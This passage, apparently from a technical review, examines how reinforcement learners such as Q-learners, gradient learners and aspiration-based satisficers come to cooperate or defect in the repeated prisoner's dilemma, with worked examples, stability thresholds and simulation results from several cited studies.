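The theorem's conditions on the starting values follow from these steps. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 5 and 6.5. If it started below 5, the estimate for defecting would never fall far enough to make the learner try cooperating. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 6.5 and 9. If it started below 6.5, the players would keep alternating, and if it started above 9, steady cooperation would lower it, possibly below the estimate for defecting. This estimate must also start higher than the one for defecting after mutual defection. When Bertrand and colleagues tried starting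 values that broke one of the conditions, the players did not reach Pavlov.

Bertrand and colleagues call such starting values "optimistic". If a learner's partner always defects, cooperating after a mutual defection is worth only 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8, so a starting value of 6 is too high by that standard, though still well below 9, the value of lasting cooperation. The high starting value takes the place of exploration, because the learner tries cooperating once its estimated value for defecting falls below its estimate for cooperating. Both players reach this point in the same round, so they avoid the long wait for two habitual defectors to explore at the same time.

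In simple Q-learning, a programmer can choose starting values that meet these conditions. In a neural network the initial estimates come from random weights, so Bertrand and colleagues suggest letting the learner first play with ε = 1/2, which makes both players choose at random. With the payoffs above, this gives a value of 7.25 to defecting and 7.05 to cooperating in every state. The learner therefore prefers to defect, but its value for cooperating is also fairly high because random players often both cooperate and earn 3.6 each. These values don't meet all of the theorem's conditions, since 7.05 is above 6.5. Even so, following the updates by hand with a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration leads to Pavlov after nine rounds. The conditions guarantee this result, but some starting values outside them also lead to it.

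The learning rate mainly affects the speed. The number of rounds in each stage grows in proportion to 1/α, so at α = 0.01 the same path would take roughly ten times as long. When Bertrand and colleagues varied R from 3.5 to 3.8, with T and S rising by half as much, the pair also reached Pavlov sooner at higher values of R.

### What sharing a table does

Players who share a table and don't explore never receive T or S, so the learner in effect faces a simpler problem in which cooperating always gives a reward of 3.6 and defecting always gives 2. The players defect at first only because their starting values favour it, and they stop when experience corrects those values.

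Neither the three stages of the proof nor the conditions on the starting values involve T or S. The same argument would show that a pair reaches lasting cooperation with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, even though Pavlov isn't a best reply to itself there. Bertrand and colleagues rule out such cases by separately assuming that γ is above the Pavlov threshold. The theorem without exploration therefore shows how a pair can reach mutual cooperation, but not that the players have learned to resist the temptation to defect, because they never receive T.

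The learner's final strategy also counts as Pavlov partly because of how the learner started. Unlike some other cooperative strategies, Pavlov defects after the players' actions have differed. In this process their actions never differ, so the learner never updates its entries for those states. It would defect in them because it began with a preference for defecting everywhere. If it had begun with a preference for cooperating in those states, it would have ended with a more forgiving strategy but behaved in exactly the same way.

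Two separate learners would follow the same path if they started with identical Q-values and never explored. Each would make the same choice, receive the same payoff and apply the same update, so their tables would stay identical. But if one explores by cooperating while the other defects, it earns 1.8 and the other earns 3.8, so their estimates no longer match. Players who share a table may also act differently in a round, but they still have the same estimates in the next one, so when cooperating comes to look better, it looks better to both players at once.

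### When the players explore

With exploration, the learner sometimes receives T and S, so the Pavlov threshold starts to matter. In a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learner that had reached Pavlov would sometimes defect by accident and eventually learn that defecting is worth slightly more than cooperating. With Bertrand and colleagues' payoffs, it would learn that cooperating is worth more. At γ = 0.6 and with exploration close to zero, defecting once is worth 3.8 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.36 × 9 = 8.24, compared with 9 for cooperating.

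Their second theorem keeps the conditions on the starting values, begins after a mutual defection, and requires ε to be below one half and small enough for Pavlov to remain a fixed point. It then says that if

α ≤ C log(1/ε) / log(1/δ),

the learner reaches either Pavlov or lose-shift with probability at least 1 − δ, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Here δ is the chance of failure that one is willing to accept, and C is a constant. According to the theorem, C doesn't depend on γ, the payoffs or the starting values, but the proof establishes only that it doesn't depend on α, and the bounds it uses contain all the others.

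The guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of Pavlov because Bertrand and colleagues also count lose-shift as a cooperative policy. Two players who use lose-shift cooperate only every other round and average 2.8 in this game, compared with 3.6 under Pavlov. Lose-shift is not a fixed point, because a lose-shift partner cooperates after a mutual defection and then defects in the following round whatever the learner did. The learner can therefore take T instead of R without reducing its later rewards. The theorem also doesn't show that a pair stays at a cooperative policy after reaching it. A pair that keeps exploring at a constant rate could leave, and the theorem doesn't establish how often it would cooperate.

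The proof shows that exploration seldom disturbs the path much. A single update can change a Q-value by at most α(T − S)/(1 − γ), which is 0.5 in the example with α = 0.1. Reducing α to 0.01 cuts this to 0.05, but the path then takes ten times as many rounds and includes ten times as many experiments, so the total disturbance stays about the same on average. A small ε keeps that average low, and a small α makes a large departure from it unlikely. In the 23-round example with ε = 0.01, there is a 63% chance that neither player experiments before the pair reaches Pavlov.

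To test this, Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of many combinations of α and ε, all with optimistic starting values. Cooperation was most likely when α and ε were both small, as the theorem predicts. At ε = 0.01, the Q-values followed nearly the same path as without exploration. At ε = 0.2, the players never learned to cooperate. Each player then departs from its preferred action in 20% of rounds, so after a round in which both chose the same action, they choose different actions 32% of the time.

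The equations in Bertrand and colleagues' appendix imply that, for these payoffs and γ = 0.6, Pavlov remains a fixed point up to an ε of about 0.26. This seems to contradict their explanation of the failure at ε = 0.2, which is that Pavlov is then no longer a fixed point. Exploration does, however, shrink the advantage of cooperating over defecting after a matching round, from 0.76 without exploration to about 0.12 at ε = 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, random variation in the payoffs would typically move each estimate by roughly 0.2, enough to reverse their order repeatedly. Frequent exploration also gives the learner many early experiences of cooperating alone, which could lower its optimistic estimate of cooperation before the partner starts cooperating.

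The same sequence can occur in a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a network instead of a table. It first played against a random opponent and came to prefer defecting in every state. It then played against itself for 10,000 iterations, with γ = 0.8, while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01. It began to cooperate after rounds in which only it had cooperated, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation. At around iteration 6,000, it went back to defecting after rounds in which only it had cooperated, which completed the Pavlov strategy. This network did experience mismatched actions, so it had to learn what to do after them and couldn't keep its starting preference. But the evidence comes from five runs in which both players used the same network.

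### Two learners with their own tables

Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis, because both proofs depend on it. Other researchers have studied separate learners, but with different simplifications.

Usui and Ueda had the players take turns learning. One player learned against a fixed partner until its Q-values settled, then the two switched roles, and so on. Each player faces a fixed environment during its own turn, so Q-learning's usual convergence guarantee can apply. With T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, the Pavlov threshold is γ = 2/3. In simulations with these payoffs, a learner facing a Pavlov player learned to play Pavlov at γ = 0.9 and to always defect at γ = 0.2, as the theory predicts.

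Against grim trigger at γ = 0.2, the learner learned to cooperate, although theory predicts defection below the threshold of 0.4. Because the punishment is permanent, the learner could try defecting on a cooperator only once per game, which gave it very little evidence to learn from. That trial earned the highest payoff, 6, but with a learning rate of 0.2 it raised the learner's estimate of defection's value from 0 to only 1.2, when the true value was 6.25. When Usui and Ueda made the grim-trigger player take the wrong action 1% of the time, the pair sometimes returned to mutual cooperation, so the learner could try again, and it correctly learned to defect.

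Learners won't necessarily find a fixed point, even if one exists. Meylahn and Janssen (2022), in *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One in Symmetric Two-Player, Two-Action Games*, studied what happens when both players repeatedly switch to the best reply to each other's previous strategy. Q-learners approach this behaviour if they keep their strategies fixed for a long enough batch of rounds, update from the whole batch, and then start another. Of the equilibria that Meylahn and Janssen found, only Pavlov can occur in all three games they examined: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the hawk-dove game.

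But best replies seldom lead to Pavlov in the prisoner's dilemma. Barfuss and Meylahn calculated that, even with the most favourable payoffs and settings, only four of the 256 pairs of strategies lead to it. Part of the difficulty is that perfect learners can keep switching strategies without ever using the same one. Suppose γ is above the Pavlov threshold, player A uses Pavlov and player B always defects. A's best reply is to always defect, and B's best reply is Pavlov. If both switch at the same time, they exchange strategies, and they will do so again after every batch.

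### Why imperfect learning works better

Barfuss and Meylahn then made the learning less perfect, one step at a time. They used Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose updates use the average value of the learner's next action, including exploration, in place of the highest value. Each learner had its own estimates, which started at random. Their version of ε-greedy picks at random among both actions when it explores, and the condition for Pavlov to be stable is

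γ > [2(T − R) + ε(R + P − T − S)] / [2(1 − ε)²(R − P)].

At ε = 0, this threshold is the same as before. With one of their payoff sets, T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, the required γ rises from 0.5 without exploration to about 0.6 at ε = 0.1 and 0.93 at ε = 0.3. Above an ε of about 0.33, no γ below 1 is high enough.

A high discount factor can rule out grim trigger, an alternative to Pavlov. With these payoffs and ε = 0.01, grim trigger stops being an equilibrium when γ is above about 0.986. A very patient player whose partner is defecting does better to keep cooperating, even though it loses about 0.2 a round, because the partner will eventually cooperate by accident and the two will then cooperate for a long time.

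Next, Barfuss and Meylahn gave the learners perfect information about each other's current strategies but let them move only part of the way towards the values this information implied. They tried 250 random sets of starting values for each combination of settings, with γ = 0.99. When α and ε were both below 0.1, at most 40–50% of the starting points led to Pavlov. With larger values of either setting, most starting points led to permanent defection. Learning slowly worked much better than switching straight to the best reply, but at least half of the pairs still didn't reach robust cooperation.

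Finally, they replaced perfect information with what the learners could observe in batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. They set ε to 0.1 and the learning rate α to 0.3, and simulated 1,000 pairs. The share of pairs using Pavlov climbed steadily to over 80%, while the shares using grim trigger and always defecting rose and then fell. The improvement can't be due to a more favourable learning rate, since 0.3 is above the range that worked best with perfect information.

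Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random variation in the learners' experience drives pairs out of the other two strategies more easily than out of Pavlov. This is probably because the pairs differ in how often they visit each state. At ε = 0.1, two habitual defectors both cooperate in about 10 rounds of each 4,096-round batch. Each defector cooperates again right after such a round only about once every two batches, so its estimate of the value of doing so may depend on a single lucky or unlucky round, and the pair can easily misjudge cooperation. Two Pavlov players both cooperate in more than 3,000 rounds of a batch, and each tries defecting after about 170 of them, so they keep collecting good evidence that defecting leaves them worse off. Even their rarest choices come up about 10 times each per batch.

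This is encouraging for cooperation between separate learners, but the evidence comes from simulations, and Barfuss and Meylahn had no theory of how the random variation works. They found that nearly all pairs ended up using Pavlov within 2 million rounds over a wide range of batch sizes, learning rates and exploration rates. But an ε of 0.3 led to little cooperation, and very low exploration rates made learning slow. All these learners were ε-greedy, and Barfuss and Meylahn left open whether the result holds for learners that explore in proportion to how good each action looks.

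Learning to cooperate can also take a long time. Learners that updated after every round, as in ordinary Q-learning, also cooperated almost always in the end, but they needed on the order of a million rounds. Updating in batches reduced this to around 100,000. The shared-table pair in the earlier example needed 23, though it also had carefully chosen starting values. Two firms whose software changed prices once an hour would need more than 11 years to play 100,000 rounds.

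Barfuss and Meylahn conclude that Sandholm and Crites probably saw little cooperation between learners because their runs were too short and included too little exploration. This is reasonable, since Sandholm and Crites's learners usually stopped exploring after about 2% of each run. But their payoffs, proportional to 5, 3, 1 and 0, put the Pavlov threshold at exactly 1, so Pavlov would not have been an equilibrium however long the learners played. Longer runs might have produced other kinds of cooperation, but reproducing Barfuss and Meylahn's result would have required different payoffs.

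### Patience and learning rate together

Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, present a map of how two Q-learners behave at different learning rates and discount factors. The map comes from an earlier study with T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.2 and ε = 0.01. It has three regions:

| Learning rate | Discount factor | Outcome |
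|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High cooperation, which the players sustain with Pavlov |
| Low | Low | Some cooperation, but at a lower level |
| High | Either | Mostly full defection |

The top row matches Barfuss and Meylahn's finding that learners do best when they keep more of their past experience and give weight to later rounds. Zheng and colleagues attribute the defection at high learning rates to the partner's behaviour becoming too unpredictable for coordinated patterns to last.

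The cooperation between impatient learners needs a different explanation. With these payoffs, the threshold is 0.2 for Pavlov and about 0.17 for grim trigger, so no cooperative strategy is a fixed point below about 0.17. Any cooperation below that level must come from mistaken estimates, much as it does between learners without memory.

The Pavlov threshold is only 1/6 in the game that Vassiliades and colleagues used, so their memory-one learners, though impatient, could still have been patient enough for Pavlov. Vassiliades and colleagues also found that a high learning rate helped, which is harder to reconcile with the map and may depend on their payoffs and exploration schedule.

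Near the border between high cooperation and full defection, the map also shows large differences between the two players' payoffs. A study of self-play alone would miss these differences, because players who share a table and don't explore always earn the same. The unequal outcomes are probably not equilibria. When exploration is rare, Barfuss and Meylahn report only three equilibrium pairs for memory-one learners in this game, and in each pair both players use the same strategy. But a learner can keep earning less than its partner for a long time if it rarely tries the action that would stop its partner from exploiting it.

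## Why do learners that follow their own payoff gradient usually defect?

Q-learners that end up cooperating often do so partly because of a mistake, such as an out-of-date estimate, an optimistic starting value or an unrepresentative batch of rounds. An ideal gradient learner makes no such mistakes. Its policy is a set of probabilities instead of Q-values. It calculates how its expected payoff would change if it raised each probability slightly while its partner stayed the same, and these rates of change make up its payoff gradient. It then moves each probability a small step in the direction that increases its payoff. Because it compares both actions against the same partner, it can't credit cooperation with rewards that came from the partner's earlier behaviour.

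### One payoff, two derivatives

The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, where b is greater than c. Its payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. If a player cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, the player's expected payoff in a single round is

by − cx.

The derivative with respect to x is −c. The player's own cooperation brings it nothing, so it lowers x at every step until it always defects, and its partner does the same. With b = 1, c = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, two players who start by cooperating half the time both stop completely after ten steps. In other prisoner's dilemmas the derivative depends on y, but it is always negative:

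−[ y(T − R) + (1 − y)(P − S) ].

Now suppose that one policy plays both sides. Then y = x, the payoff is (b − c)x, and its derivative is b − c. With the same numbers, the players reach full cooperation in ten steps. The only change is that the programmer treats the partner's probability as another copy of the number being adjusted, rather than as a constant. Programmers make the same choice when they decide how programs that learn from sampled games assign credit for a player's reward. Crediting only that player's own action gives an estimate of −c, while crediting both players' actions gives b − c.

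*Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves that, in symmetric games, training an agent as if its opponent mirrored its policy is equivalent to self-play with shared rewards. In the donation game, the pair's total payoff is (by − cx) + (bx − cy), and its derivative with respect to x is also b − c. Differentiating through both copies therefore makes a selfish learner maximise the pair's total payoff. The method in *Best Response Shaping* includes this update on purpose, to encourage an agent to cooperate with copies of itself. But a researcher who used it by accident could mistake the result for cooperation between selfish learners. The shared-table Q-learner that Bertrand and colleagues studied doesn't take this derivative, so its cooperation has a different cause.

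### The threshold on reciprocity

Repeating the game can give a selfish learner a reason to cooperate, because its action now can affect what its partner does next. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) worked out when this reason is strong enough for learners using reactive strategies, which depend only on the partner's last action. A reactive strategy is defined by p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected, which they call "forgiveness".

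The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, so its r is 1. Players that always cooperate or always defect have an r of 0 because they don't respond to what their partner does.

Suppose the learner cooperates in a share x of all rounds, and its partner has the values p₂, q₂ and r₂. The partner cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and with a probability higher by r₂ after a cooperation, so in the long run it cooperates in a share q₂ + r₂x of rounds. The learner's average payoff is then

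b(q₂ + r₂x) − cx = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x.

Each extra unit of cooperation costs the learner c and brings back br₂. Cooperating more therefore pays only if

r₂ > c/b.

Raising either p or q makes the learner cooperate more, so its gradient raises both when the partner's reciprocity is above c/b and lowers both when it is below. The learner's own strategy affects the size of these changes but not their direction.

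With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. The table shows what happens when a learner with q = 0.3 raises its p from 0.6 to 0.7 against three partners.

| Partner's p₂ and q₂ | Partner's r₂ | Learner's payoff at p = 0.6 | Learner's payoff at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.230 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.176 | 0.163 |

Most strategies fall below the threshold. If we draw p and q at random between 0 and 1, r exceeds 0.5 one time in eight. In about three-quarters of random pairs, both players start with a reason to cooperate less, and in one pair in 64, both start with a reason to cooperate more.

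Learners that estimate their gradient from sampled games have the same difficulty. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reports an experiment in which memory-one learners were trained in self-play with REINFORCE, a standard method of this kind. Each game had a 5% chance of ending after every round, so future rewards mattered a good deal. Even so, the players cooperated reliably only when T was so low that cooperating was the dominant action and the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), which is about learners that anticipate each other's updates, also describes the cooperative equilibria of the repeated game as notoriously hard to reach by self-interested learning.

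In a simulation in *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021), two players who followed their exact gradients could still converge on cooperation. Both started with some chance of cooperating after a round in which they had cooperated, so each had something to lose by defecting.

### Two populations of 2,500 learners

Wolfe and Plotkin then simulated populations with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Each of 2,500 learners started with a random p and q, played everyone in the population, and followed the exact gradient of its average payoff. Every probability had to stay between 0.001 and 0.999, so even the most consistent defectors cooperated occasionally.

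In one population, every learner had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, each learner had its own fixed rate, drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.39, so the average was still about 0.2. The population with equal rates ended in constant defection, with payoffs near zero. The population with varied rates ended close to generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections, here about half of them. Its members earned almost 0.5 a round, the payoff for full cooperation. They were as selfish and short-sighted as the learners in the other population, and their updates had no random component.

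### Why slow learners matter

Both populations became less cooperative at first, because every learner's gradient points towards a lower p and a lower q when its partners have random strategies. The fast learners were soon defecting almost all the time.

Their defection changed the direction in which the other learners' strategies moved. A learner surrounded by defectors hardly ever sees anyone cooperate, so its payoff depends almost entirely on its response to defection, q, and very little on its response to cooperation, p. Against a population of pure defectors, q therefore falls 999 times as fast as p.

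If a fast learner starts with a high p, its p drops a lot in the first few steps, while the gradient still lowers both p and q substantially. A slow learner has barely changed by the time most of the others are defecting. If its learning rate is 0.01 and its q is still 0.9, its q takes about 180 more steps to reach the minimum. Its p falls by less than 0.001 over those steps, so it ends up close to tit-for-tat.

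At this stage, every learner had reached the minimum q, and they differed only in p. Wolfe and Plotkin tested how much the learning rates still mattered. When they gave the population with varied rates a single low rate, it still went on to cooperate. When they gave the population with equal rates varied ones, it still went on to defect. So the spread of p largely determined whether a population cooperated. The average p did not predict this, because the population that later defected had a higher average but a lower maximum, and cooperation needed a few learners with a very high p.

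Those few can be enough because reciprocal learners have a strong effect on one another. When q is near zero, the contribution of one partner to a learner's gradient for p is proportional to

(br₂ − c)(1 + r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)²,

where r₁ is the learner's own reciprocity. For a learner with r₁ = 0.9, an equally reciprocal partner contributes about 21 and a pure defector −0.5, so one such partner outweighs about 40 defectors. The reason is that when two strongly reciprocal players happen to cooperate, each keeps returning the other's cooperation for many rounds, and a slightly higher p makes these runs longer. A pure defector has r₁ = 0 and doesn't benefit from such runs. For it, the same two partners contribute 0.76 and −0.5, so about 40% of the population would have to be highly reciprocal before it had a reason to change.

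The most reciprocal learners were therefore the first to raise p and then q. This made cooperation more rewarding than defection for the others, and the defectors were the last to follow. By step 5,800, every learner had reached the maximum p, and the average q was 0.41.

The threshold also explains why forgiveness stopped rising at about half. A player with p close to 1 and q close to 0.5 has an r of 0.5, which equals c/b. Every strategy earns the same against such a partner, so the gradient is zero. If the whole population became more forgiving, r would drop below c/b and defecting would again earn more than cooperating. Generous tit-for-tat also avoids the problem that rules out tit-for-tat as a fixed point for Q-learners, because it makes both actions equally good.

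Wolfe and Plotkin proved that generous tit-for-tat is the only resting point for a population in which everyone has the maximum p. They also proved a condition under which a population moves to tit-for-tat, but only for learners whose q stays at the minimum. The simulated learners started raising q before they met that condition, so the evidence that populations complete the whole path comes from simulation.

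### How far the result extends

Generous tit-for-tat is easy to disturb. Suppose every learner has a learning rate of 0.2 and raises its q by one millionth. Reciprocity is then slightly below c/b, and Wolfe and Plotkin proved that the population never returns. In simulations of 500 disturbances for each kind of population, learners with equal rates never got back to the maximum p. Learners with varied rates always did, because the slow learners again kept a high p while the others' p fell.

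Cooperation also required a large enough ratio of benefit to cost. More variation in learning rates lowered the required ratio, though at some ratios no amount of variation helped. The ratio and the variation almost completely determined the outcome with 1,000 learners, but with ten learners the same settings could lead to either cooperation or defection.

When Wolfe and Plotkin added random noise to every update, a population with equal learning rates also approached generous tit-for-tat, a cooperative strategy. But isolated pairs of noisy learners still usually defected. By step 1,240, 98.9% of 1,000 such pairs were cooperating in less than 5% of rounds, while the other 1.1% stayed close to full cooperation. That 1.1% is not far from the 1.6% of random pairs (one in 64) in which both players start above the threshold. The noise was weaker in the pairs than in the populations, so the comparison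 doesn't isolate the effect of having only one partner. But the result fits the explanation, since a pair has no other players who could preserve reciprocity while the two of them lose it.

Varied rates can only preserve reciprocity that already exists, so the population has to include some highly reciprocal strategies at the start. The model also leaves out strategies that depend on a player's own last action, such as Pavlov. Wolfe and Plotkin note that the wider set of memory-one strategies includes extortionate ones, which might change the stage at which the outcome is decided.

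### Learning from a series of strangers

An earlier study produced cooperation among learners with equal learning rates by changing who played whom. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 memory-one learners with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At each step, a learner played one partner for an average of 10,000 rounds and then moved slightly along its exact payoff gradient against that partner.

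When learners kept the same partner throughout, their average payoff ended only slightly above 1, because few pairs learned to cooperate. When they got a new random partner after every step, the average first fell and then rose to 3, with the entire population cooperating. In a simplified version with reactive strategies, most learners first moved towards constant defection, but cooperation spread because some stayed close to tit-for-tat and made cooperating worthwhile for whoever they met. The population then became more forgiving.

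Changing partners made people less cooperative in Danieli's experiment, but her participants got a new partner after every round. In the simulation, each pair played thousands of rounds before separating, which left plenty of time for reciprocity.

It is less obvious why a single learning rate was enough here but not in Wolfe and Plotkin's population. They attribute the difference to the brief encounters. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't fall below zero. Suppose nine out of ten partners would lower a learner's probability of cooperating by 0.01, and the tenth would raise it by 0.02. If a learner already at zero meets these partners one at a time, it stays at zero after each of the nine but moves up after the tenth. If it responds to all ten at once, it follows the average, −0.007, and never leaves zero. The two studies also used different payoffs and starting strategies,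 which may explain some of the difference.

McAvoy and colleagues found that groups had to be large enough, but they could not identify a simple minimum size. The starting strategies also mattered. Cooperation took about 100,000 steps when many learners started with probabilities of cooperating near 0 or 1, and about a million when all values were equally likely. If everyone had started by always defecting, changing partners would not have helped. The initial amount of cooperation doesn't predict the outcome. Two players who always cooperate and two tit-for-tat players both start by cooperating in every round, but the first pair slides into defection while the second continues to cooperate. This fits the reciprocity threshold, since r is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

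Large groups also learned to take turns defecting when T = 9, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1. Alternating in this way earns players an average of 4 a round, compared with 3 for always cooperating. Most fixed pairs ended up defecting instead of alternating. Changing partners doesn't always help, though. In a game in which two players need to settle into different roles, fixed pairs came close to the best average payoff, and the larger population had trouble reaching it.

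### How much the future has to count

In both models, later rounds count exactly or almost as much as the current one. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied Q-learning and actor–critic learning and derived how much weight learners must give to the future for cooperation to be stable. An actor–critic learner adjusts its action probabilities directly, as a gradient learner does, but relies on values it estimates from its rewards.

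Geng and colleagues proved that a set of strategies is stable under either method if each action it prescribes earns the player strictly more than the alternatives, counting discounted future rewards. Cooperation fails this test in a single round of the donation game because it earns c less than defection at any exploration rate. The same difference appears as −c in the gradient. Other settings give learners a reason to cooperate if γ is high enough. The last column of the table uses b = 5 and c = 1, the values from Geng and colleagues' simulations.

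| Setting | Cooperative strategy | Condition for stability | Minimum γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players meet repeatedly | Grim trigger | γ > c/b | 0.20 |
| Two players meet repeatedly | Pavlov | γ > c/(b − c) | 0.25 |
| Players see a stranger's reputation with probability m = 0.9 | Cooperate with players in good standing | γm > c/b | 0.22 |
| Joint cooperation keeps the benefit at 5, and any defection cuts it to 2 | Always cooperate | γ > c/(5 − 2) | 0.33 |

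The conditions for grim trigger and Pavlov are the standard ones in different notation. In Wolfe and Plotkin's game, c is half of b, so the threshold for Pavlov is 1, and Pavlov would not have been stable there even with a larger set of strategies.

The ratio c/b keeps appearing because the bargain is the same. A learner pays c now in the hope of receiving b in the next round. If its partner is reactive, cooperating raises the probability of receiving b by r, and the learner discounts that benefit by γ, so cooperating pays when

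γr > c/b.

Cooperation therefore requires the product of patience and reciprocity, γr, to exceed c/b. With γ = 0.6 and r = 0.8, the product is 0.48, which is too low when c/b is 0.5, even though γ and r are each above 0.5. Against a tit-for-tat partner, r is 1, so the condition becomes γ > c/b.

These conditions determine whether cooperation can last, but not whether learners will reach it. In the simulations of repeated play, Q-learners started with a preference for defecting and learned to play Pavlov, with γ set to 0.999. That is far above the threshold of 0.25, so the result is little evidence of what happens near the threshold. Geng and colleagues, like Barfuss and Meylahn, attribute the escape from defection to chance variation in the learners' batches of rounds. They tested this in the stag hunt, a game in which both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable even in a single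 round, and found that smaller batches led to faster escapes. An exact gradient has no such variation, so a learner with perfect information can keep defecting where a less well-informed one would escape.

Geng and colleagues also let actor–critic learners choose among 100 reactive strategies. The population moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat and then to generous tit-for-tat, much like the learners with varied rates. But it then cycled among generous tit-for-tat, always cooperating and the reverse of tit-for-tat, while overall cooperation stayed close to 100%.

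### What the learner has to compute

Wolfe and Plotkin call their learners' knowledge minimal because each one knows only the direction in which its payoff rises fastest. But calculating that direction exactly requires b, c, and the p and q of every learner in the population. A learner that sees only its own rewards has none of these numbers and would have to estimate the direction by experiment.

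McAvoy and colleagues' learners need exact information about only one partner at a time. In a variation, each learner tried a slightly different strategy against its current partner and kept it if its payoff improved. The population still did almost as well as possible. With this method, a learner doesn't need a gradient or any knowledge of its partner's strategy, but it must reliably compare two payoffs. In the earlier table, raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 against the most reciprocal partner increased the payoff from 0.230 to 0.250. Payoffs in single rounds range from −0.5 to 1, so a learner would need roughly 6,000 rounds with each strategy to detect that difference with reasonable confidence. The partner would have to keep its own strategy fixed throughout.

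Geng and colleagues assume much less. In repeated play, their learners see both players' last actions and update on their own sampled rewards. Only the stability analysis uses exact values. REINFORCE also learns from sampled rewards but failed to find cooperation in the 2017 experiments, so replacing an exact gradient with a noisy estimate isn't enough by itself. Wolfe and Plotkin leave open whether their population would still reach cooperation if each learner estimated its gradient from a sample of partners.

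## Are there learning rules that need only their own payoffs and still reach cooperation?

A learner that sees only its own payoffs doesn't have to look for the highest one. It can settle for a payoff that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, built a rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma on this idea. Each player has an aspiration, the payoff it currently regards as acceptable. If its last payoff was at least that high, it repeats its action. Otherwise it may switch, with a probability that depends on how far the payoff fell short. After each round, the aspiration moves a little towards the payoff just received:

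aspiration ← (1 − α) × aspiration + α × payoff.

The player needs to know only what it did and what it earned. It never compares the two actions, so it doesn't discover that defection dominates.

Stimpson and Goodrich later simplified the rule. In their version, aspirations start high, and a dissatisfied player picks at random among all its actions, including the one it has just played. Crandall (2005) analysed this version in detail in *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games*.

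### A run from a high aspiration

Suppose Alice and Bob use Stimpson and Goodrich's version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both start with an aspiration of 4, and α is 0.1. The table shows one way the game could go, with Alice's numbers first.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Payoffs | Aspirations afterwards | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 3.70, 3.70 | Neither |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | 3.83, 3.33 | Alice |
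| 3 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 3.55, 3.10 | Neither |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 3.49, 3.09 | Neither |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | 3.14, 3.28 | Bob |
| 6 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 2.93, 3.05 | Neither |
| 7 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 2.74, 2.85 | Neither |
| 8 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.76, 2.86 | Both |

Both players cooperate in round 4, but the payoff of 3 satisfies neither of them because their aspirations are still higher. By round 8 their aspirations have dropped below 3, so mutual cooperation satisfies both players and they repeat it. Their aspirations then rise towards 3 without passing it, and neither player experiments again.

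While a player's aspiration is between 1 and 3, the player repeats its action after a payoff of 3 or 5 and decides at random whether to switch after a 0 or 1. The Pavlov strategy is the same except that it always switches after a 0 or 1. A Q-learner has to learn Pavlov state by state, but here the behavior comes from a single number, the aspiration.

### Which starting points and speeds work

If both aspirations are between 3 and 5, only a payoff of 5 satisfies either player, and they can't both earn it in the same round. The average payoff works out to 2, so both aspirations fall. If one drops below 3 before the other, that player averages about 1.7, which tends to keep its aspiration above 1 while the other player's falls.

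Once both aspirations are between 1 and 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players. They reach it by chance in an average of eight rounds after a mutual defection, or ten after a round in which only one of them defected. But if a player's aspiration falls to 1 before then, mutual defection can satisfy that player. At α = 0.01, an aspiration of 3 takes at least 110 rounds to fall that far, even if the player earns 0 every time. The chance that the pair goes all 110 rounds without mutual cooperation is about 3 in a million. At α = 0.5, an aspiration of 3 falls below 1 after two payoffs of 0 in a row.

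Crandall's general proof uses the same comparison. As α approaches 0, the time an aspiration needs to move any given distance grows without limit, while the random search takes no longer. He proves that every two-player game has some starting aspirations from which slow learners almost certainly reach an efficient outcome, or one very close to it. An outcome is efficient if no other would give both players more. A player who doesn't know the payoffs can't calculate these starting aspirations, but it can play at random for a while and then start from the highest payoff it has seen, which works in most of the games that researchers study.

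Low starting aspirations can prevent mutual cooperation. If both players' aspirations start at 1 or less and both players start by defecting, they are satisfied immediately and defect forever. If Bob's aspiration starts at 0 and Alice's at 4, and Bob cooperates while Alice defects, both are satisfied and Alice exploits Bob in every round.

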